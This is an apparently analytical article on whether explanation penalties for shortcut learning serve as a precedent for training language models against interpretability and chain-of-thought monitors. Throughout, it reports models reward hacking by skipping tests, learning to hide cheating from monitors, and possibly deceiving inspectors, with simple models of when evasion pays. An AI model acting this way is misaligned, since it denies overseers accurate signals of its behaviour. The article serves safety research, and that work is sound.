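# Right-for-the-right-reasons training as a precedent for training against interpretability monitors

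## Shortcuts, explanations and monitors

Right-for-the-right-reasons training is a group of machine-learning methods that penalise a model for relying on features its designers consider irrelevant, even when those features lead to correct answers. The name comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which opens with the example of a model for deciding which pneumonia patients should get care first. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than other patients, when in fact asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Its training records were accurate, but hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, and these patients had done well as a result. The model could not separate the danger of the illness from the effect of the treatment, so a hospital that relied on it might have sent home patients who badly needed to be admitted.

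Ross and colleagues describe the model as a predictor of hospital readmission, but in the original account, a 2015 conference paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues titled *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the target is the probability of death. The paper describes a mid-1990s project that hoped to treat low-risk pneumonia patients outside hospital. One program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death, because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers assumed that these had learned the rule too. They could easily have fixed that fault by dropping the asthma feature or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because nobody could say what other rules of this kind the networks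 contained. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer readable model to the project's data, and the asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and they suspected a similar cause.

Asthma was a shortcut for these models, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions that matter, which here are those of a patient whom nobody has treated yet. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases, including image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but fail when the cow is on a beach. In a toy example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars were at the top right or bottom left and moons were at the top left or bottom right.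 The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location instead of shape. Ordinary test data could not have exposed this, since they come from the same source as the training data, where classifying by location gives the same answers as classifying by shape. Exposing it takes a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

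Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if its learned rules generalise well and agree with what domain experts know. Researchers can test generalisation on a shifted test set, but in medicine they often cannot collect one. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to obtain unbiased data. Without such a test set, researchers have to look inside the model, or at least find out what it responds to.

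### What explanation methods, probes and monitors read

A neural network passes its input through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. An explanation method attributes the output to parts of the input. One well-known method, LIME, alters an input many times and fits a simple model to how the prediction changes. Ross and colleagues preferred the input gradient, the derivative of a model's output with respect to each input feature, which measures how much the model relies on that feature locally. If ŷ is the predicted risk and x is the entry for asthma, then ∂ŷ/∂x gives the direction and rate of change in the prediction when the entry changes slightly. In the pneumonia model, this derivative would be negative. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as making the prediction, so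 a training procedure can do it for every example at every step.

With images, researchers usually draw the result as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that an explanation method credits for the output. A map that highlights the grass and not the cow reveals the shortcut. But Ross and colleagues note that far from the boundary between two answers, an input gradient can be zero even for a feature that matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that such methods identify which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some methods' explanations hardly change when the model's weights change.

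A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers compute between input and output. The linear version in Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, takes the activations h of one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), which turns weighted sums of the activations into probabilities. Alain and Bengio trained only W and b. They took care that the probes never influenced the model and suggested thinking of them as thermometers, a comparison that no longer holds once someone trains the model on the probe's output.

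A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov (2021) stresses this in *Probing Classifiers*, noting that in some experiments probes recovered properties that were of no use for the model's task. Detecting a behaviour also does not remove it. Barez and colleagues describe a language model in which researchers had planted a hidden behaviour. Simple probes could tell almost perfectly whether its trigger was active, but standard safety training left the behaviour in place.

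Many language models now write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often another language model, that reads this text and flags suspicious passages so that a developer can block the response or examine it more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. On hard enough tasks, the model has to use the text as working memory. On easier ones, it often writes out its reasoning anyway, though this tendency is less dependable. Some chains of thought have included statements of intent as blunt as "Let's hack". But the paper also warns that the text can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the activations, so a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. Monitorability is how well a model's behaviour can be predicted by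 reading its chain of thought. From here on, "monitor" means any detector that reads a model's activations or chain of thought and flags bad reasoning or behaviour.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to a reference model's. If the grader scores only final answers, the chain of thought is not scored directly, so, as Korbak and colleagues observe, it may contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. This matters for detecting reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such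 as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, mentions a model that always adds a "skip" marker to difficult tests. Such a model may be following a narrow habit without reasoning about its reward, in which case a monitor would find little evidence of reward hacking in its chain of thought.

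Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks.

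### Penalising an explanation and penalising flagged reasoning

An explanation penalty is a loss term that increases when an explanation method shows a model relying on a feature that somebody has marked as irrelevant. In the pneumonia case, a doctor could mark asthma, and training would then push the gradient for asthma towards zero while still optimising for correct predictions. Ross and colleagues state the premise that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing the explanations to match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. They reported gains on shifted test sets for classifiers in which they had planted the shortcuts.

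Training against a monitor means letting the monitor's output affect the loss, the reward or the training labels. In the simplest version, the model loses reward whenever a probe or a language-model judge flags a problem. This resembles right-for-the-right-reasons training, since in both cases developers find a sign of bad reasoning and train the model until the sign goes away. Some researchers think developers should never train against a monitor.

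The signs differ in that an input gradient is a mathematical property of the model's own function, while a probe or a judge is a separate classifier that makes its own errors. A person who marks a feature has already identified the fault, as when a doctor marks the entry for asthma. A probe or a judge is meant to detect something like deception or cheating, which nobody can mark on an input in that way.

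Suppose a monitor flags a coding model whenever its reasoning mentions skipping tests, and each flag reduces the model's reward. After enough training the flags stop, but that alone doesn't show why. The model may have stopped skipping tests and started writing code that works. Or it may have learned evasion, which means keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect without triggering the monitor. In this case, the model would still skip tests but no longer mention it in its reasoning.

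Both outcomes occur in experiments. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained with a simple penalty kept reward hacking and learned to respond in ways that made the monitors less accurate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports evasion when the probes stayed fixed during training, and less harmful and more honest behaviour when the researchers kept updating them. The worry about evasion is therefore well founded, but a given training run will not necessarily produce it.

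To tell the outcomes apart, a developer needs evidence that was not used in training. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, conclude that a low reading is not enough without a separate check of behaviour. For the coding model, this check could be a set of tests that it never sees. Where behaviour is harder to score, developers can check the result with a held-out monitor, which they keep out of training. They can also train a new probe on the model after its training has finished. Belinkov's caution applies to this probe too. If the probe still finds the property, the model still represents it and a monitor may still be able to read it, but the model may or may not act on it.

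Even a behavioural check can mislead if the model recognises it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a well-behaved model and one that pursues whatever its grader rewards can look identical while being graded. The stars and moons experiment had a milder version of this problem, since location and shape gave the same answers until the researchers moved the shapes. The remedy was simple because the researchers knew which feature to change and the small network could not recognise a test.

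Ross and colleagues also knew the shortcuts in their data and could build test data without them. A developer who trains a language model against a monitor may be closer to the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, who could name one bad rule and worried about others they could not name. Experiments with explanation penalties can still inform that developer's choice, provided that whatever made those penalties succeed or fail is also present when the penalty is based on a monitor's verdict.

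## Arguments for and against training on a monitor

The best-known argument against training on a monitor comes from a list of reasons why advanced AI might kill everyone, published in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is item 27 in *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's edited version of the list. Yudkowsky argues that "[o]ptimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because optimising a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

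Some simple bookkeeping shows when the harmful part would win. Suppose a coding model earns g more reward by cheating than by honest work, and loses λ each time the monitor flags it. If the monitor always flags open cheating, open cheating pays only when g is larger than λ. But the model could also disguise its cheating. The disguise costs some reward c, since reasoning that has to look innocent may work less well, and the monitor still flags a share p of the disguised cheats. Disguised cheating then pays better than honest work when

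g > c + λp.

The developer can remove the incentive to cheat openly by raising λ. But if the monitor misses every disguised cheat, p is zero and raising λ does nothing to deter disguised cheating. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate any of these quantities. Most replies to him argue, in effect, that g is small in practice or that a developer can keep c or p large.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). An AI produces an output X by a method M, and a developer studies M with an interpretability technique T. The developer may train on X, but never on M or T, because T is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving. Mowshowitz was writing about a new OpenAI paper in which models trained against a monitor kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their chains of thought. He thinks that fooling the monitor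 is the best solution for the model but harder to find than not cheating, so a model under a little pressure stops cheating, and under much more it learns to cheat without getting caught. If he is right, a short training run can look like a success only because it ended before the model learned to fool the monitor.

Mowshowitz thinks that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model, even indirectly, applies some of the pressure his rule forbids. For example, a developer might notice a cheat in the chain of thought and fix the coding task that allowed it. The reward never depended on the monitor, but the cheats that survive are the ones it missed. The OpenAI researchers had raised this possibility themselves and had found no evidence of it so far. Training only on outputs doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*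 reports that it can also make the reasoning look safer than it is.

Small pressures matter more if they accumulate over many rounds of training. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 answers involve cheating, 99 in ways the monitor can detect and one in a way it can't. If each round of training halves the detectable kind, about one answer in 10,000 still involves cheating after ten rounds. Nearly all the remaining cheating is hidden, but the developer is much better off. Now suppose that cheating also earns reward, so that each round multiplies both kinds by 1.5 before the monitor halves the detectable kind. After ten rounds, the hidden kind has grown from 1 to about 58 in 10,000, and the detectable kind has shrunk from 99 to about 6. Training against the monitor halves detectable cheating each round in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward for cheating.

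A developer could avoid the regrowth by using the monitor only once, at the end, with no reward-driven training afterwards. But "once" has to mean something stricter than one training run, because a run consists of many updates, and each can reinforce a disguise that happened to evade the monitor.

### Replies to the rule

Taken to its limit, the broad reading would stop developers from acting on a monitor at all, which would leave them little reason to build one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post that collects arguments on both sides and tentatively favours some training against monitors, lists many responses between penalising the model and doing nothing. A developer can discard the flagged samples or fix the task that encouraged cheating. A language model can also describe in general terms what went wrong, and the developer can then train on examples of reasoning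 that follows a better principle. The post argues that this last option teaches the model what to do, rather than only punishing what the monitor caught. That seems plausible, though the monitor still determines which faults get this treatment.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects to singling out interpretability. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that developers always train on some imperfect stand-in for the behaviour they want. By convention, they train freely on a model's final answers, avoid training on its chain of thought and mostly ignore its activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat these differently and thinks that whether to train on each depends on facts that nobody has yet established. He also thinks that using a model's internals could make some goals easier to specify,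 such as acting for the right reasons rather than behaving well only because it knows someone is watching.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts that the cases are alike but draws the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he thinks even training on human ratings of a model's answers is a terrible idea, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. The post replies that developers have trained today's language models this way, and the models are mostly helpful and honest. It concedes that they also cheat on tasks and oversell incomplete work, which are the kinds of fault to expect if Wentworth's argument is right.

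Bronson Schoen, whose comments the same post quotes, gives a more specific reply to Nanda. He argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has nothing further upstream to check, so if the bad behaviour disappears, they can't rule out that the model has only obscured its internals. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques. If simple linear probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and a probe for one concept may survive damage to a probe for another. They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda thinks that outsiders could easily test for obfuscation, but that critics should also show that the damaged tool was useful.

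Nanda's argument for training on a monitor concerns g, the reward for cheating. Gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If the model has an acceptable way to do well, the monitor only has to be harder to defeat than that way is to learn, but if the model can do well only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. For example, a model that can already solve its coding tasks gains little by cheating, whereas a model given impossible tests can pass them only by cheating.

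Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the danger comes from a conflict between two rewards, so he would allow feedback on reasoning or on results, but not both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him as saying that feedback on the reasoning alone is probably fairly safe, but that it trains the model to imitate a teacher and won't produce the best performance. He says feedback on results alone leads to a lot of reward hacking, but developers can at least see it in the chain of thought. In the terms used above, rewarding results creates g, and penalising the reasoning then gives the model an incentive to disguise g.

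Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to choose what a model learns. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its co-founder Tom McGrath imagines training a model on mathematics written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. A developer might try to delete the pirate-related directions from each update, but this fails because pirate speech still lowers the training loss, so the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath calls such attempts fighting gradient descent and says that some algorithms avoid it, though the essay doesn't explain how they work. An explanation penalty faces the same difficulty with the pneumonia records, because using asthma reduces prediction error as long as asthma predicts survival in the data.

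McGrath admits that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply train through it. He reports that a modified version, in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, continued to work in Goodfire's research on made-up claims. The more ambitious plan is limited because a developer can select only among the parts of an update that the tools identify correctly, so unwanted learning could continue in the rest. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate.

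Critics commenting on Nanda's post feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to the companies that build the most capable models. Nanda said he would be surprised if that was its plan, and that changing their training systems would be very painful for those companies. One commenter replied that adding a probe's output to the reward would take them a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this change would be only "fairly annoying", which weakens one of his reasons for thinking the research carries little immediate risk.

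The danger may also depend on how much the model relies on the feature the probe detects. If a deception probe detects a tone that often accompanies lies, the model can drop the tone and keep lying almost as well, so c would be small. If the probe detects something the model needs in order to plan the lie, hiding it would spoil the plan, and c would be large. Wentworth hopes for tools of this second kind, based on concepts that any capable mind would have to form. He regards present detectors as improvised stand-ins that would fail when it matters most. Belinkov's caution applies here too, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show which kind of feature it detects.

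Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain for ideas about AI, calls Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument "100% right" for straightforward training of language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) makes an exception for tools thorough enough to catch every bad thought, though he considers this a long shot. His main exception is for a learner that, unlike a language model, keeps beliefs and desires in separate systems. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn the content of a belief into a reward. In Byrnes's simplified model, beliefs change when predictions fail, and a separate system of desires scores beliefs and plans. The reward changes the desires without directly changing the beliefs it was computed from, so learning doesn't push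 the beliefs to become unreadable.

Byrnes added a correction a few days after the post. A system might have one deceptive plan that sets off a probe and another that doesn't. If it tries the undetected plan by chance and earns reward, it will repeat that plan more often. The separation stops the reward from directly creating a plan that evades the probe, but the reward can still reinforce one that already exists. He still considers the design less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion thread from the same month, suggests that there is probably a theory that distinguishes good ways of connecting interpretability to reward from terrible ones, and that somebody should develop it.

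### When a held-out monitor helps

Many of these replies rely on keeping some monitors out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts Matt MacDermott's argument for doing this, which uses the following example. A developer has a list of training methods, only 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model, one with the aims its developers intended. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models are aligned. But if models can easily learn to get around the test and the developer adds it to the loss, every model passes and only 10 per cent of them are aligned.

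Discarding models that fail works in this example because the developer draws methods from a fixed list and needs five or six attempts on average to find a model that passes. A developer who kept adjusting the methods until models passed would also be optimising against the test, but more slowly.

Suppose the developer in the example has trained against the first test, so that all 100 models pass it, and then applies an equally accurate test that played no part in training. If this second test still catches 90 per cent of the misaligned models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so half are aligned. If it catches only half of the misaligned models, because the tricks that defeat the first test often defeat it too, the aligned share falls to about 17 per cent. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the first test, it catches none of the misaligned models, so 9 aligned and 90 misaligned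 models pass and the share is about 9 per cent. The developer therefore needs to know how often the second test fails on models that have learned to beat the first, which can't be inferred from its accuracy on ordinary models.

Two monitors may fail together because, for example, they learned from the same examples of deception or depend on the same language model's judgment. Goodfire proposes training with interpretability tools that take little compute and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final test. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far all share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the two sets can be. He has more hope for flexible tools, such as separate models that learn to answer questions about activations.

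Nanda is particularly worried about retraining a probe during training, for example every 100 steps. He expects retraining to make the method more effective, but also to teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read. He thinks that if the probe is frozen instead, a developer could probably train a new one afterwards. The results of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* support his guess that retraining makes the method more effective.

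If training moves bad reasoning out of the chain of thought and into the activations, every monitor that reads only the chain of thought will miss it, however much those monitors differ. A useful check then has to use something else, such as a probe or a hidden behavioural test. Probes offer more variety, because a developer can train them on different data and at different layers, or train new ones after the model's training ends.

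*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. A developer may train on some measures of good behaviour if it keeps others, which tend to fail in different cases, out of training. This rule is more defensible than a complete ban because it identifies what the developer could lose.

The rule is still hard to apply. To measure how often two monitors fail together, the developer needs examples of models that have evaded one of them, which are the models a monitor is least likely to detect.

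### Three claimed differences from shortcut correction

Someone could accept that explanation penalties work on shortcuts and still deny that they are a precedent for language models. They could point out that language model developers still need the monitor after training and can't name the bad reasoning in advance, and that the model may know it is being watched.

Mowshowitz's rule is based on the need for the monitor after training. Ross and colleagues could check their models on shifted test sets, so they would have lost little if training had made the input gradient uninformative. A company that runs a language model, however, wants its monitor to keep working on requests that nobody has tested. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers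 of protection. The Forum recommends, as an industry norm, that developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal.

But this difference depends more on what other checks exist than on the kind of model. The pneumonia researchers had no shifted test set, so an explanation that stopped being informative would have been a serious loss. A developer with good hidden tests for a coding model can do without a monitor for cheating on those tasks. The loss also depends on how useful the monitor was. In February 2026, Nanda wrote that he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments was still experimental. He considers the chain of thought clearly useful, and a developer can't replace it after training as easily as a probe. So for now, the argument against training on a monitor is stronger for the chain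 of thought than for probes.

An explanation penalty is precise because someone has specified the fault in advance. A developer trying to prevent deception has only examples of it and a detector that generalises from them, which may be wrong about kinds of deception missing from the examples. Disguised cheating can escape detection through those errors, which is how p becomes small.

Some bad behaviour in language models is easy to name, however. Mowshowitz describes two tricks that OpenAI found in its coding models, ending the program early and skipping the tests. OpenAI dealt with both by hand. But in the pneumonia case, a penalty on asthma would have done nothing about the unidentified rules that the researchers feared. The precedent therefore applies best when the developer can state the fault precisely, and least well to a broad category such as deception, where a monitor would be most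 useful.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may have been trained on text about monitors or may infer that it has one. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a strategically aware system can choose its visible behaviour to deceive its inspectors, including about whether it is strategically aware. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that highly advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions deliberately. Such deception would undermine monitors, and also hidden tests of behaviour if the model can recognise them.

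It would also undermine the policy of leaving the monitor out of training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers should probably not optimise chains of thought, but warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can keep its deception out of them anyway. Mowshowitz agrees, and advises against any long-term plan that depends on an AI not figuring something out. Such a model would still find it harder to hide its deception on hard tasks, because it needs the chain of thought as working memory even if it knows about the monitor.

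Training against a monitor gives a model feedback about which ways of evading it work, and the model can use that feedback without knowing the monitor exists. An explanation penalty gives an image classifier the same kind of feedback, so the classifier could learn to produce explanations that avoid the penalty while still using the shortcut the penalty was meant to discourage.

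## What an explanation penalty constrains

Whether a classifier can satisfy an explanation penalty and keep its shortcut depends on exactly what the penalty measures. Ross and colleagues train with a loss that has three terms. For one training example with features x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

−Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Training adds up the first two terms over all the examples and counts the last one once.

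The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. ŷₖ is the probability the model assigns to answer k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The term equals minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, so it is near zero when that probability is near 1. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between two rules that fit the training data equally well, such as location and shape in the stars and moons experiment.

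The second term is the explanation penalty. For each feature of each example, the mask A contains a 1 if an annotator has marked the feature as irrelevant in that example and a 0 otherwise. In the pneumonia records, a doctor would enter a 1 for asthma. The derivative measures how fast the summed log-probabilities change as the feature changes, and squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. The third term, weight decay, adds up the squares of all the model's weights θ. It favours small weights, which tend to give smoother functions.

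Ross and colleagues penalise the derivatives of the log probabilities because this worked best in practice, and some algebra suggests why. Suppose a model chooses between two answers by converting a score z, its logit, into a probability p. The derivative of p with respect to an input feature is p(1 − p) times the derivative of z. At p = 0.99 that factor is about 0.01, so a penalty on the derivative of p would be almost zero for a confident model, even if it relied on a marked feature. The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of z, and at p = 0.99 this factor is −0.98, so the penalty still works on examples that the model classifies with confidence. It disappears when p is one half, but this matters less because training pushes most examples away from that point.

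Ross and colleagues decided against also asking for large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in many good models they should be small far from the boundary between two answers. For an irrelevant feature, the target gradient is zero. The researchers penalised marked features rather than deleting them because annotators make mistakes and a feature may matter in some examples but not in others.

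Developers can't choose λ₁ in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. Those data normally contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are of similar size. If the penalty is much smaller than the cross-entropy, the model can keep using the shortcut with little increase in the total loss. If it is much larger, the cross-entropy hardly matters, and the model ends up guessing. On test data, accuracy was highest where the two terms were about equal, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. In most of their experiments, λ₁ was 1,000 and λ₂ was 0.0001.

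### Zero penalty with full reliance

Suppose that a shortcut s takes only the values 0 and 1, like the entry for asthma, and that a model's output is

f(s) = 3s² − 2s³.

The output is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1. Its derivative is 6s − 6s², which is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero for every patient, although the output depends entirely on s.

The problem is more obvious if this output is rescaled and used as a logit. If z = 10f(s) − 5, the model gives a probability of 0.7 per cent when s is 0 and 99.3 per cent when s is 1. If s always matches the answer in the training data, the cross-entropy is about 0.007 per example. Raising λ₁ has no effect, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. The straight line z = 10s − 5 gives the same two probabilities, and therefore the same prediction for every possible patient. But its derivative is 10 everywhere, so with λ₁ at 1,000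 its penalty is about 97,000 per example.

The penalty can also make the opposite error, penalizing a model for a feature it doesn't use. Adding 10s(1 − s) to a model's logit changes nothing for any patient, since the term is zero at both values of s. But the term's slope is 10 at s = 0 and −10 at s = 1, so the penalty will usually be nonzero.

Both errors occur because the penalty is computed from the derivative only at 0 and 1, while the difference that matters, f(1) − f(0), equals the derivative added up over the whole interval between them. In the stretched example, the slope peaks at 15 at s = ½, but the penalty is never computed there because every patient's asthma entry is either 0 or 1.

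The cubic formula isn't essential. Ross and colleagues' networks use units that output max(u, 0), where u is a weighted sum of their inputs. Two such units can compute

½[max(4s − 1, 0) − max(4s − 3, 0)],

which is 0 up to s = ¼, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 from s = ¾. Penalising the second derivative as well, one of the directions that Ross (2018) suggests in his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, would catch the cubic, which curves at both ends. It would miss this ramp, and it would also miss the smooth function 6s⁵ − 15s⁴ + 10s³, whose first and second derivatives are both zero at 0 and 1.

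So a model can satisfy the penalty either by ignoring the marked feature or by using it but having an output that is flat in that feature at every training example.

### What decides which model training finds

Smoothness limits how much a model can rely on a feature when its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at the training examples. Suppose the slope can change by at most M per unit of s. If the slope is zero at both ends of a unit interval, it can reach at most M/2 in the middle, and the output can change by at most M/4 across the interval. Moving the logit by 10, as in the stretched example, therefore requires M to be at least 40. A smoother model can't rely on s that heavily without incurring a penalty at one end or the other.

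Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) formalize this argument in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. It has a length scale for each feature, which is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. They require the derivative with respect to the shortcut to be zero at every training example, then calculate how much the output changes when the shortcut moves by a distance δ. Their lower bound on the change is proportional to δ and to the average of 1/(length scale)². The change is small only if the length scale is long, meaning the function is very smooth. The proof relies on several approximations, so it is better evidence about what the change depends on than about its exact size.

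They also analyse a network with one hidden layer and conclude that the change grows with the sum of the squared weights. Here the derivation supports only an upper limit, which also holds for a network trained without a penalty. Small weights guarantee low reliance on every feature, relevant or not, but zero gradients at the training examples don't guarantee this.

Heo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with points on a plane, where the vertical position was the shortcut. A network that ignored the shortcut would separate the classes with vertical lines. When they used the gradient penalty without weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical near each training point but curved between them. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

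However, weight decay doesn't distinguish between relevant and irrelevant features, so it can make a network less sensitive to both. Heo and colleagues measured this on images in which one half showed a handwritten digit and the other half was a decoy that revealed the answer. In the network trained with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but the gradient on the digit was only about four times as large, so the network had become insensitive to the whole image. Training with the penalty favors this outcome because halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter.

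Some of the success of explanation penalties may be due to smoothing from weight decay. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) removed masks from the training data for digits with a small grey patch as the shortcut. The methods that used weight decay did about equally well however many masks remained, but changing the weight decay made them worse. The researchers suspected that in much of the earlier work weight decay had mattered more than the penalty, or had at least been indispensable. Weight decay can't fully explain Ross and colleagues' results, because they kept it at the same low setting with and without masks, and their networks overcame the shortcut only with masks.

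At that setting, weight decay does little to discourage a flat-ended ramp. In a network with one hidden layer, the squared weights, excluding constant terms, must add up to at least 20 for the straight line z = 10s − 5 and at least 40 for a function that rises by the same amount but is flat at both ends. With λ₂ at 0.0001, the difference adds 0.002 to the loss for the entire training set. In the inequality g > c + λp from the last section, the ramp is a disguise with p equal to zero, and weight decay adds almost nothing to c. So something else probably led these networks to the honest rule.

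One possible explanation is that the honest rule was easy to learn. Ross and colleagues tested networks on small coloured images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the networks learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant on enough images, the networks switched to the top-row rule. The corner rule was probably easier because four corners can match in only 4 ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways. Penalising the corners also slowed learning when there were few training images.

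The researchers then penalised both rules, leaving no permitted rule. The networks did no better than guessing, and their explanations became noisy, which suggests that the networks did not easily find a hidden way to use the forbidden pixels. But the researchers had raised λ₁ from 1,000 to a million for this test, and they warn that such a strong penalty may have made the accuracy misleading. On the digits with grey patches, they repeatedly penalised whatever the previous network had relied on most. The first network used the patches and the next used the digits, but by the last round some explanations pointed to the patches again. These results fit Nanda's argument that a model is less likely to defeat a monitor when it has an acceptable way to do well.

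The strength of the penalty matters too, but a stronger penalty is not always better. As Ross and colleagues increased λ₁ and the number of marked images in the colour experiment, the networks used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of settings rather than switching all at once. On Heo and colleagues' half-decoy images, raising the weight of the gradient penalty from 10 to anything between 20 and 1,000 reduced accuracy. A strong enough penalty can stop training from favouring use of a shortcut that shows in the gradient, but more strength can't make training favour ignoring the shortcut over using it with zero gradient, because the penalty is zero in both cases.

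### Penalising a region instead of a point

Heo and colleagues proposed changing the marked features during training and requiring the model to keep giving the right answer. Their loss adds the cross-entropy for the worst change within a chosen distance κ. If κ is 1, this exposes the stretched cubic, because changing s from 1 to 0 turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one and raises the cross-entropy from 0.007 to about 5. If κ is only 0.1, the logit falls from 5 to 4.72, and the cross-entropy hardly changes. The method therefore needs changes large enough to move the feature from one realistic value to another.

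They argue that this kind of training can limit reliance on the shortcut without heavy smoothing. Their upper limit on the change in output is proportional to what they call coverage, the greatest distance along the shortcut between any possible input and the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. If training succeeds for every value of the shortcut, both the distance and the limit are zero.

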